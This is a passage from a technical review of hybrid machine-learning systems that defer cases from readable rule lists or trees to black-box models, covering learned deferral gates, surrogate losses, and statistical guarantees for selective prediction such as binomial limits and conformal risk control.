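- **A changed caseload.** Both models trained on data with few examples of some classes and then faced a test with equal numbers of each. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, and the small model's confidence did not reflect this.

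In each situation, a trained gate did better than the threshold. When the researchers removed the problem, the threshold was about as good.

The noisy-label result matters most for hybrids because much of their data, including the COMPAS and Texas employment records, also has noisy labels. A confidence threshold would fill the set of cases deferred to the black box with ones that no model can get right.

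The gates in these experiments were small neural networks that took the first model's class probabilities as input. In one version, the gate learned from held-out cases to predict a score of +1 if only the recipient was right, −1 if only the first model was right, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. The system deferred a case when the predicted score exceeded the penalty set for deferring. This works only if the recipient's mistakes follow a pattern that the gate can learn. When the dog specialist had also trained on 8% of the other pictures, the pattern was weaker, and a gate with only two small hidden layers overfitted and did badly on new images.

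Later comparisons do not give gates a clear advantage over thresholds. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports that two trained systems deferred the right images at first, but chose much less well once they deferred more than about 15% or 40% of cases, depending on the system. One of them also appeared to have learned an unwanted short-cut. Thresholds were hard to set because the models were overconfident and a tiny change in the cut-off could make the system defer everything. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a learned rule showed no detectable difference from a plain threshold at any deferral rate, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gain of half a percentage point or more. There was little to gain from deferral in that test because the recipient was right on 87.5% of cases, compared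 with 92.7% for the first model.

How well confidence works as a deferral rule depends on the model. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that choose commands in a game and can defer to a slower reasoning model. Deferring the 30% of decisions on which one fast model was least confident raised accuracy from 56% to 75%, close to the 76% that a perfect choice of deferrals would have reached. For two others, deferring by confidence was no better than deferring at random, although they were the most accurate of the models without training on the task. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy that its confidence will be a good deferral rule.

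Deferring more cases can also make results worse. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models looked for several types of false statement in text, and the strongest model passed its least confident items to weaker ones. For three of the types, accuracy peaked when it passed on 20% to 30% of items and eventually fell at higher rates. For another, every deferral rate tested made the results worse. Even a recipient that is better overall may be worse on particular cases, as found in studies of machine translation and rubric-based grading that *EpiArb* (2026) cites.

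### Training the model and the gate together

All the methods so far take the first model as given. Learning to defer trains the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can concentrate on the cases it will keep. The quantity to minimise is the system's error:

true loss = [model wrong and case kept] + [recipient wrong and case deferred]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A training algorithm usually improves a model by adjusting its weights in many small steps, following the direction in which the loss falls. Here, most small changes alter no decision, so the loss stays flat and there is no downward direction to follow. The loss jumps when a case moves from right to wrong or from kept to deferred. Finding the minimum directly is computationally intractable for most kinds of model.

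Mozannar and Sontag therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Their model gives a score to each class and one more to the option of deferring, and a standard formula turns these scores into positive shares q that add up to one. The system takes whichever option has the largest share. For a training case whose true class is y, the surrogate is:

surrogate loss = −log q(y) − [recipient right] × log q(defer)

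The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the share of the correct class rises. The second term falls as the share for deferring rises, but it applies only if the recipient got the case right. Otherwise, giving any share to deferring does nothing to lower the loss. A developer can also give the first term less weight on cases the recipient gets right, so that the model learns mainly to classify the cases the recipient gets wrong.

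To see why this works, suppose that 70% of a group of identical applications should be accepted and 30% refused, and that the recipient is right on 80% of them. The average surrogate loss is lowest when the shares for accepting, refusing and deferring are in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, or 39%, 17% and 44%. Deferring has the largest share. This agrees with the optimal rule for free advice, which defers here because the recipient is right more often (80%) than a model that accepts every application (70%).

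Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent. This means that minimising it would lead to the best possible decisions under the true loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. Plausible surrogates can lack this property. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system chooses a recipient and whether to buy extra information for that recipient. The true loss for recipient A is 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while for recipient B it is 0.20 either way. The best choice is A without the information. A natural surrogate multiplies a loss for the choice of recipient by a loss for the choice of information, and one version of it rates each recipient at twice the square root of the product of the two true losses. A's rating is 0.60 and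 B's is 0.40, so the system picks B, which has the lower rating. A's rating is higher only because it includes the 0.90 loss from an option that nobody would use, and more data would not correct this.

Consistency is a weaker guarantee for a readable model, because the model is deliberately inflexible. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study a guarantee that accounts for this restriction. If some model of the permitted kind could make the whole system perfect, then minimising the surrogate loss must also produce a perfect system. Earlier losses for several recipients lacked this property, and the paper introduces new ones that have it. But the guarantee applies only where an error-free system is possible, which excludes recidivism and most lending data.

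### More recipients can make the system worse

An institution may be able to defer cases to several recipients, such as an opaque model and two teams of reviewers. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that the usual surrogate losses perform worse in practice when recipients are added, although in theory an extra recipient can never hurt because the system can ignore it.

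This happens because each recipient who gets a case right adds another term to the surrogate, and all the options divide the same total. With one recipient who is right on 80% of the applications above, the ideal shares of the two classes were 39% and 17%, a gap of 22 percentage points. With ten such recipients, they are 7.8% and 3.3%, a gap of 4.4 points. The correct class still has the larger share, but a model learning from limited data can easily confuse the two. The researchers call this underfitting because the classifier fails to learn distinctions it could have learned if trained alone.

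One experiment tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with simulated recipients who specialised in different breeds of dog. Increasing the number of recipients from 4 to 20 raised the system's error from 42.7% to 48.0% with the surrogate just described, and from 45.8% to 66.6% with another common one. With real annotators on a data set called Chaoyang, going from two recipients to eight raised the error from 1.3% to 3.4% and lowered the share of cases that the model kept from 54% to 41%.

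The proposed remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one recipient per training case, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. The class shares then stay at half or more of the true class probabilities, however many recipients there are. The error stayed between 41% and 42.1% on ImageNet but still rose from 1.2% to 2.0% on Chaoyang.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that PiCCE lowers the score of every other recipient who was right. One recipient's small early lead can then grow, and the system may stop using a specialist who is valuable on a few rare cases. Their model instead has one output for the class probabilities and a separate output for each recipient's chance of being right. Their loss beat the usual surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons on images of clothing. With this design,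 an institution can also check its deferral rule by comparing each recipient's estimate with that recipient's actual record.

### Have these methods worked with readable models?

There is very little evidence on learning to defer with transparent models. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) remark in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that interpretability plays no role in learning to defer, and the main experiments in this literature train neural networks on images or text. The surrogate losses used in learning to defer also need scores that change smoothly, which a rule list does not have.

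The case for training the model and the deferral rule together is strongest when the model is simple. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a model that can only draw a straight line between the classes. No straight line separates the classes in the larger group, but the recipient of deferred cases classifies that group perfectly. A model trained alone compromises between the groups and probably does badly on both. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and defer the larger one. A neural network could learn both groups, so it would gain less from joint training.

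They also describe an earlier method that trained a linear model in this way. It deferred new cases according to their similarity to deferred training cases, and it was practical only for small data sets. More recently, *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) applies a consistent loss to models that first predict concepts people understand and then use them to predict the answer. The system can therefore explain in terms of the concepts why it deferred the final decision, but the step from the raw input to the concepts remains opaque.

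The rule learner HybridCORELS-Post needs no surrogate because it minimises the true loss on the training data, plus small penalties for length and deferral. However, it can consider only short lists made from a fixed set of candidate rules, and the black box must already be trained.

### How a gate can spoil an explanation

Frost and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if everyone who meets the stated condition gets the same decision. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that she was refused because her credit utilisation is above 20%. If that explanation is sufficient, she knows that nobody above 20% gets a loan and that she has to lower hers to get one.

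A separate gate can make the explanation false. Suppose two applicants are both above 20%. The gate sends one to the rule, which refuses her, and the other to the black box, which accepts him. She was refused because of both the rule and whatever led the gate to apply it to her. If the gate is a neural network, nobody can tell her what that was.

Suppose 1,000 applicants match the rule and the gate sends 300 of them to the black box. If the black box disagrees with the rule on a fifth of those, 60 people get a loan despite meeting the condition for refusal. The 700 who were not deferred still count towards coverage, as if each had received a complete explanation. Coverage therefore means less when the gate is opaque than when the rules decide who is deferred.

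When a system defers only the cases that match no rule, its explanations remain sufficient, though a complete explanation may be longer than the matching rule. For the third rule in the COMPAS list, it includes the fact that neither of the first two applied. Frost and colleagues point out that the earlier rules can be left out if the institution only has to explain unfavourable decisions and every rule in the list leads to one. Any rule whose condition the applicant meets is then enough to explain the refusal.

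They also list Ferry and colleagues' method among those without sufficient explanations, on the grounds that such methods typically use a gate. That seems wrong for HybridCORELS, which defers only the cases that no rule matches. A confidence threshold is also harmless if the confidence depends only on which rule a case matches, but a threshold on the black box's confidence has the same fault as an opaque gate.

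### Gates that people can read

The rule that defers cases can itself be transparent. Schwartz and colleagues use a single decision tree in which each leaf, or end point, either gives a prediction or defers to the black box. Everyone whose case reaches the same leaf gets the same treatment, so the explanations are sufficient. A person whose case is deferred can see which of her features led to the deferral, but not why the black box decided as it did.

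The choice at each leaf is simple arithmetic. With β as the charge for each deferred case, as before, a leaf defers if

black box's mistakes + β × number of cases < tree's mistakes

If a leaf has 100 training cases and 70 have a positive outcome, predicting "positive" for all of them makes 30 mistakes. If the black box makes 15 mistakes on the same cases and β is 0.1, the total for deferring is 15 + 10 = 25, which is below 30, so the leaf defers. At β = 0.2, the total is 35 and the leaf predicts. This is the rule for a fallible recipient, applied to the average of a group instead of to one person. It requires only a count of the recipient's mistakes in each leaf, not a model of the recipient.

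Schwartz and colleagues compare three ways to build the tree. The simplest grows an ordinary tree without considering the black box, then decides which leaves should defer. The second takes the black box into account at every split, and the third uses an exact search to find the best tree. Across 15 data sets, the three approaches' average scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Their theory explains part of this result. Suppose that the black box is equally accurate everywhere, that the best tree without deferral has an error of e, and that s is the black box's error plus β. The simple method can keep every leaf or defer every leaf, so its cost per case is at most the smaller of e and s. A leaf that predicts its more common class is wrong at most half the time, so deferring it multiplies its cost by at least 2s. Even a more sophisticated method therefore can't reduce the total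 below 2s × e, and the gap between the methods is at most e × (1 − 2e). This limit is 8 percentage points for a tree with 10% error and never more than 12.5. The measured gaps were far smaller on average. Several small data sets had larger ones, of up to 10.9 points, but no method was consistently ahead on them.

The assumption that the opaque model is equally accurate across cases also makes a confidence threshold optimal, but it often fails. Uneven accuracy adds another term to the bound. In the introductory example, the opaque model was right on 96% of the easy cases and 76% of the others, which made up 30% of the total. This term is then at least 4.2 points if a tree can separate the two groups. Schwartz and colleagues also built an artificial data set with an opaque model whose accuracy was very uneven, and both of the more careful methods beat the simple one on it.

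In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) use several small trees in sequence. A leaf in one tree can defer cases to the next tree, and only the last tree defers to the black box. Their example for bicycle rental data has two trees with 13 leaves in total. Two leaves of the first tree pass cases to the second, and three leaves of the second pass them to the black box. The sequence can also be written as a rule list, with one rule for each leaf that makes a prediction.

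Heile and colleagues warn that the overfitting described earlier also distorts deferral, because the system tends to defer the cases that the black box has overfitted. In their tests, the black box's error on deferred cases was sometimes more than ten times the trees' error on the cases they kept. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the deferred cases are harder. To reduce the rest, Heile and colleagues retrain the black box after each tree, giving deferred cases full weight and other cases less weight the further they are from the deferred region. This refines the weighting that Ferry and colleagues use, which gives all covered cases the same weight.

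Heile and colleagues also tried a confidence threshold on a readable model, a logistic regression that deferred cases with an estimated probability near 50%. Their trees were more accurate than this system at the same deferral rate on all four data sets where a black box clearly beat a single tree. But the two systems also have different base models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the trees' readable deferral rule.

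### Rules that assist an opaque model

In some hybrids, the opaque model instead decides the confident cases and the rules decide the rest. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025) describes one such system. Its rules come from FOLD-R++, an algorithm that learns rules with exceptions, such as "no heart disease if certain conditions hold, unless an exception applies". The system uses the opaque model's prediction if that model's confidence is above 0.6, and the rules' prediction otherwise.

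The researchers tested four opaque models on five small medical data sets. The largest improvements were for a support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier.

| Data set | SVM alone | Hybrid | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 63.5% | 71.3% | 74.3% |
| Autism screening | 72.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Breast cancer | 95.2% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| E. coli proteins | 57.1% | 87.5% | 95.2% |
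| Kidney disease | 91.4% | 93.1% | 62.0% |

In the three data sets with large gains, the rules alone did better than the hybrid or almost as well, so an institution could have used them for everyone. The SVM was also a weak starting point. On the autism data, its accuracy and F1 score were the same as those of a model that gives everyone the same answer. Random forests, which were much stronger, did not improve significantly on any data set and became significantly worse on two.

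The confidence scores look unreliable. In one case, the SVM predicted autism with a reported confidence of 0.01, although a model choosing between two classes should have a confidence of at least 0.5 in the class it picks. The nearest-neighbour models never changed, probably because they used the software's default of five neighbours, which always gives the majority at least three votes and so a confidence of at least 0.6.

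Letting the opaque model decide first defeats most of the purpose of a hybrid, even when the score is better. The opaque model decides every case it is confident about, and its confidence also determines when the rules apply, so two patients who match the same rule can get different predictions. The system still produces a rule-based explanation for every patient. In one case, the neural network correctly predicted with near certainty that a woman's breast tumour was malignant, while the rules classified it as benign. The system kept the network's prediction but attached an explanation for why the tumour was benign.

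## Setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee

A developer must choose a cut-off for a confidence-based deferral rule, or a stopping point for a Companion Rule List. Chow's rule gives the cut-off if the developer can assign numerical penalties to mistakes and deferrals. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) note that these penalties are often hard to set, and let the developer choose a maximum error rate instead. For example, an institution might allow at most 1% of the transparent model's decisions to be wrong, then have that model decide as many cases as it can within that limit.

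A developer starts by drawing a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate on accepted cases against coverage. Unlike Wang and Lin's curves of system accuracy, it leaves out the deferred cases. The developer takes labelled cases that were not used in training, sorts them from most to least confident, and calculates the error rate among the first case, the first two, the first three and so on. Suppose there are ten cases and the model is wrong on the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth.

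| Cases accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Error rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

With a limit of 20%, the developer would accept six cases, the highest coverage with an error rate within the limit, and use the sixth case's confidence as the threshold. The error rate can fall as coverage rises, as it does here from 25% at four cases to 17% at six, which is a problem for some of the methods below. For a rule list, the curve has only one point per stopping place.

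### Why the area under the curve can mislead

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. For these ten cases, that is the average of the ten error rates, 18.9%. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the area is an estimate of the error rate expected if coverage were picked at random.

The average gives great weight to a few confident mistakes. A mistake on the most confident case counts in every error rate along the curve, including the early ones calculated from very few cases. By the formula in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a mistake at confidence rank r among N cases adds (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/N) ÷ N to the area. In a sample of 1,000, a mistake on the most confident case counts nearly 11 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

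Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a case where this reversed a comparison. On a standard set of small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and ranked its predictions better, but had the worse area. A handful of confident mistakes, out of 446, caused the reversal, and they were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Records with noisy labels, such as the COMPAS data, could easily produce the same effect.

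Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the mistakes at each threshold by all cases instead of by the accepted ones. A mistake on the top case then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. If a is the model's accuracy and AUROC is the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six data sets. However, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes that AUGRC ranks two confidence scores for the same model exactly as AUROC does, because the model's accuracy, a, is the same for both.

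Neither area is much use to an institution that must run its system at one threshold. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how a system that does well at 50% to 70% coverage can have the better area but perform worse at 80%. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical curves even when one makes more serious mistakes. Traub and colleagues also consider the error rate at the chosen threshold to be the appropriate measure for a specific application.

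### From an observed error rate to a guaranteed one

An error rate read off the curve is only an estimate. If a model's true error rate is b, it gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of b at which this probability is 5%:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

No mistakes in 100 accepted cases therefore supports an error rate below about 3%, and no mistakes in 300 supports one below about 1%. When there are k mistakes, the limit is the value of b at which the chance of k or fewer would be 5%:

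Σ (from j = 0 to k) of C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. Three mistakes in 300 accepted cases is an observed error rate of 1%, but the lowest limit it supports is 2.6%. To support a limit of 1%, a developer needs 299 accepted cases with no mistakes, 473 with one, 628 with two or 1,049 with five. At 50% coverage, the held-out sample must be twice as large as the number of accepted cases needed.

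Planning for the minimum of 299 accepted cases is risky, because a model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gets them all right only 22% of the time. With 1,049 accepted cases and up to five mistakes allowed, the same model passes about 57% of the time.

The calculation also holds only if the developer fixed the threshold before looking at these cases. A developer who tries 20 thresholds that are all slightly too lenient has 20 chances to pass one by luck, each of up to 5%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, so each of the 20 must pass at 0.25%. A 1% error limit then requires 597 accepted cases without a mistake, instead of 299.

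Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, keeps this cost down by testing few thresholds:

1. Sort the m held-out cases by confidence and place the threshold at the middle case.
2. Compute the binomial limit for the accepted cases, dividing the allowed chance of failure by the number of steps, which is log₂ m rounded up.
3. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
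4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, until the steps run out.

With 5,000 held-out cases, this takes 13 steps. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers at 99.9% confidence. On the photographs that Traub and colleagues later used, a network with an overall error rate of about 6.5% could decide 78.6% of images under a 1% error limit, and it was wrong on 0.92% of those it decided. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the better of two networks could decide 26% of images under a 2% limit. The procedure is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), for instance, uses it to decide when to trust a molecule's identification from its mass spectrum.

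The correction accounts only for the thresholds that the search visits, even though the search chooses each one based on the previous result. This is reasonable if the true error rate rises steadily with coverage, but less so if it rises and falls.

### Testing a short list of thresholds

*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a more general approach, in which the developer lists the candidate thresholds before testing them all. The following example has 2,000 held-out cases, a limit of 2% and five thresholds, so each threshold must pass its test at the 1% significance level.

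| Coverage | Accepted | Mistakes | Observed error | Supported limit | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 0 | 0% | 2.3% | No |
| 30% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.7% | Yes |
| 50% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 1.7% | Yes |
| 70% | 1,400 | 20 | 1.4% | 2.4% | No |
| 90% | 1,800 | 54 | 3.0% | 4.1% | No |

The highest coverage with a guarantee is 50%, although someone reading the curve alone would choose 70%. There were no errors among the cases accepted at the strictest threshold, but there were too few of them to support a guarantee.

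When more candidate rules are tested, each one needs more data to pass. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) trained a network that can silence a heart alarm in intensive care, keep it or defer it to staff. They wanted at most 5% of the silenced alarms to be genuine. When they tested 885 combinations of two thresholds on separate data, only one of 15 runs produced a rule that passed. When they tested 59 values of a single threshold, six of the 15 runs did. Even if none of the alarms it silences is genuine, a rule must silence at least 191 alarms to pass when there are 885 candidates, and at least 138 when there are 59.

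A developer can instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction for multiple tests, but Syed and Yasaei found that going from strict to lenient usually failed at the first test, because the strictest threshold silenced no alarms. Rule lists suit this method better because their order is already fixed and the first rule often covers many people. The developer can test the first rule, then the first two together, and so on.

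If no threshold passes, Syed and Yasaei distinguish between a shortage of data, which more labelled cases can fix, and a model that is not accurate enough. The COMPAS models are wrong so often that a 1% limit could not be certified for most of that caseload, however much data were collected.

Both problems appear in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tests 23 candidate rules for when to release a language model's answers to mathematics problems. Under a 1.5% limit, a rule passed in all 15 splits of the data, with average coverage of 76%. Under a 0.5% limit, a rule passed in only five. With 23 candidates, a rule must accept at least 1,224 answers without a mistake to pass at that limit, and ten of the splits left only about half of the 2,326 answers for calibration, which is too few. The models' own confidence scores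 did not pass at any limit tested, although they ranked answers better than chance.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee than the binomial method but higher coverage. It keeps the loss within a limit when averaged over both possible calibration samples and new cases. The binomial method ensures that at most 5% of calibration samples lead to a threshold that breaks the limit.

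Suppose the loss is 1 when the transparent part decides a case wrongly and 0 otherwise, including when it defers. Conformal risk control picks the most lenient threshold at which the total loss plus one, divided by the number of calibration cases plus one, is within the limit. With 999 cases and a limit of 5%, it allows 49 mistakes, while a binomial test of one threshold allows about 38. An institution that calibrates its system only once may prefer the stricter binomial test, because conformal risk control guarantees the limit only on average across calibration sets, and the expected loss after a single calibration may exceed it.

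This loss counts mistakes as a share of all cases, including deferred ones. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish it from the average loss per accepted case. If a system accepts 100 of 1,000 cases and gets 10 wrong, the loss is 1% over all cases and 10% over accepted cases. Limiting the loss over all cases is a poor safeguard for a hybrid with low coverage, because a rule that decides 1% of cases meets a 1% limit even if it is always wrong.

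The error rate among accepted cases is the better measure, but ordinary conformal risk control does not guarantee a limit on it. The method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, and the ten-case example breaks this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the guarantee still holds with a correction that depends on how far the threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. With 1,000 ImageNet cases and a target accuracy of 90%, accuracy was slightly below the target without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. Learn then Test was much more conservative. The correction was only 0.6 percentage points, but Angelopoulos estimated it by resampling the data, and that estimate has no proven guarantee.

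The guarantee also weakens as the number of candidate thresholds grows. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that with m thresholds and n calibration cases, the average loss can exceed the limit by an amount proportional to √(log m ÷ n). Going from 20 thresholds to 400 raises this excess by about 41%, and halving the excess takes four times as many calibration cases.

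Bai and Jin control the average loss per accepted case without testing a list of thresholds. For each new case, their method computes a score whose product with the unknown loss averages at most one, then accepts the cases with high enough scores. The method works on batches, and whether it accepts one case may depend on the others in the batch. In a hybrid, this dependence would keep an explanation from being sufficient, as an opaque gate does.

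A system can also satisfy a limit on errors by deferring nearly everything. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) therefore certify a maximum error rate, a minimum coverage and a minimum overall benefit together. They train on one part of the data, choose candidate thresholds on a second, and use a third only once, to compute the certificate. If no threshold meets all the requirements, the program reports that the task is infeasible. A simpler method did better on one of their three image data sets.

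### Why rare rules are hard to certify

A single rule can have a much higher error rate than the limit for the whole list. Suppose a list decides 5,000 held-out cases and makes 30 mistakes, which supports an error rate below 0.81%. If 20 of those mistakes come from a rule that decides 100 cases, one in five people under that rule gets a wrong decision, and the explanation they receive doesn't show this.

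Certifying that rule separately takes far more data. A rule that matches 1% of 10,000 cases has 100 matches. If it makes no mistakes on them, the lowest error limit the institution can certify is 3%, and one mistake raises that to 4.7%. Certifying a 1% limit takes 299 matches without a mistake, or about 30,000 labelled cases. If the list has 20 rules and the institution wants 95% confidence in all of them at once, each needs 597 matches without a mistake, which takes about 60,000 labelled cases for a rule this rare.

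The institution can avoid labelling 30,000 people by searching its records for people who match the rule and checking the outcomes of a random sample of 299 of them. If it finds fewer than 299 matches, it can merge the rule with a broader one, accept a looser limit or defer the cases.

Frost and colleagues give a guarantee for the list as a whole that allows the developer to learn and check it on the same data. Let k be the number of rules in the list, R the number of candidate rules, γ the minimum coverage on the training data, ε the permitted gap between training and new data, and δ the chance of failure. The number of training cases must be at least

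(16k ÷ (ε² × γ²)) × ln(2R ÷ δ)

The earlier figure of 960,000 cases comes from this formula, and is far more than the 41,188 records in Frost and colleagues' largest data set. The number of cases required doubles if the list is twice as long and quadruples if the minimum coverage is halved. Ten times as many candidates increase it by only about a quarter.

The number is so large because a guarantee based on the training data has to hold for every list the algorithm could have chosen. A held-out sample can be much smaller because it only has to test the finished list. By a standard bound of the same type, about 740 accepted cases are enough to estimate that list's error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. At 50% coverage, that requires about 1,500 held-out cases.

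### Deferring when more than one answer is plausible

Conformal prediction, the method from which conformal risk control developed, returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Bary, Macq and Petit turn these sets into a deferral rule that needs no training:

1. Use labelled calibration cases to set a cut-off so that the set contains the true answer in, say, 95% of cases.
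2. If the set for a new case has one answer, accept it.
3. If it has several, look up how accurate each expert has been at telling those particular answers apart, and send the case to the best one.

If the set is "cat or dog", for example, the case goes to the expert who best tells cats from dogs, even if another expert is more accurate overall.

Bary and colleagues compared this with four trained systems for several experts. The table shows results for one of their three networks, with the share of cases deferred in brackets.

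| | Everyday photographs | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 91.7% | 81.2% |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 80.6% |
| Best trained system | 99.6% (100%) | 89.2% (15%) |
| Conformal deferral | 99.2% (49%) | 89.6% (39%) |
| Labels per expert, trained system | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| Labels per expert, conformal deferral | 1,500 | 840 |

The method's main advantage is that it needs fewer labels, and an institution can add or remove an expert without retraining anything. On the skin images, though, it deferred more than twice as many cases as the best trained system, and the experts were simulated. The method also assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same true answer.

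The conformal guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among accepted cases. Suppose the sets contain the true answer for 95% of 1,000 cases and miss it for 50. If 500 cases have a one-answer set and all 50 misses are among them, the system is wrong on 10% of the cases it accepts. Bary and colleagues also chose the cut-off that gave the best accuracy on 700 cases, so they used it as a tuning setting in their experiments, not as a safety limit.

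### Related cases and the recipient's mistakes

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases, and most also assume that the cases are independent. The 5,037 heart alarms came from only 2,260 recordings, and alarms from one patient tend to be alike. Lee and colleagues had five models answer the same 500 problems. In such data, 300 correct decisions are weaker evidence than 300 correct decisions about unrelated cases. When Lee and colleagues counted each problem only once, their error limits became wider. A lender with several applications per customer could likewise sample one application from each. The limit also applies only to the average error over everyone covered, so it can hold overall and fail for one demographic group.

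The guarantee also doesn't cover the recipient's mistakes. If the rules decide half of all cases with a 1% error rate and staff are wrong on 20% of the rest, the system is wrong on 10.5% of cases. The binomial limit can cover the whole system if the developer counts mistakes by either part, but this requires the recipient's decision on every deferred case in the held-out sample. With 1,000 cases and 50% coverage, that means paying staff for about 500 reviews.

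## Using concepts and language models to build the transparent part

The rules in the earlier sections use inputs that a reader understands, such as age or number of prior crimes. An image consists only of brightness values for thousands of pixels, and a rule that a certain pixel must be darker than 0.3 would be useless to a doctor even if it were accurate. Raw text is a little better because words have meanings, but a single word is rarely enough to classify a document.

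Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem. A neural network turns the image into named concepts, such as "grey legs" or "striped breast", and a second model predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A reader can see which concepts led to the answer, correct any that are wrong, and get a new answer. These models are often less accurate than a black box, partly because the chosen concepts may leave out something that distinguishes two classes.

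### Taking an image classifier apart in rounds

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, use concepts to build a hybrid from an existing black box. Their method, called Route, Interpret, Repeat, rests on the idea that different groups of images need different simple explanations. It first trains detectors that read the concepts from the black box's internal representation of each image, and then works in rounds:

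1. A selector accepts the images that a simple model can handle and passes on the others.
2. A simple model, called an expert, learns to reproduce the black box's outputs on the accepted images from the concepts alone. The method then writes out logical formulas for the expert's predictions.
3. The last layers of the black box learn to specialise in the images that the selector passed on. This new black box is the starting point for the next round.

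The rounds stop when the experts cover at least 90% of the images, or when accuracy on the remainder drops below 70%.

For photographs of 200 bird species, the researchers required each of six selectors to accept at least 20% of the training images. These minimums can add up to 120% because a selector's share can include images an earlier expert has already taken. For chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs, the three selectors had minimums of 60%, 20% and 15%. Together, the experts covered 90% to 98% of the test images on every data set.

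The table gives the results for birds and for 50 kinds of animal, each with an older network (ResNet-101) and a newer one (a vision transformer). The last column is calculated from the others using the formula for system accuracy, and rounding in the published figures could change its values by 10 to 20 points.

| Images and network | Black box alone | Covered by experts | Experts' accuracy | Whole system | Implied accuracy on the rest |
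|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-101 | 88% | 90% | 86% | 84% | 66% |
| Birds, transformer | 92% | 95% | 91% | 90% | 71% |
| Animals, ResNet-101 | 89% | 91% | 87% | 86% | 76% |
| Animals, transformer | 99% | 94% | 97% | 94% | 47% |

The images left at the end are the hard ones, and the original black box also did badly on them. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts do not compromise the black box's performance, but they compare the experts' accuracy on the easier images with the black box's accuracy on all the images. If the first bird network also got about 66% of the leftover images right, it must have got about 90% of the others right, compared with 86% for the experts. In all four tests, the whole system was two to five percentage points less accurate than the black box.

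Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how well a concept bottleneck model does when it decides every image. On the birds with the older network, such models scored between 65% and 81%, below the hybrid's 84%. On the animals, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 88% with the older network and 94% with the newer one, which was at least as good as the hybrid, without deferring any images to a black box.

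The experts are also harder to read than the rule lists in the earlier sections. Each is a small neural network, and the method extracts its formula afterwards, one image at a time. It starts with the most heavily weighted concepts, adds more until the expert gives its original answer, and writes the formula from those. With the older network, one expert needed an average of about 80 of the 108 bird concepts to identify a rhinoceros auklet, which is too many for a readable formula. With the newer network, the corresponding expert needed six. The selectors are also neural networks, which weakens the explanations as already described for opaque gates.

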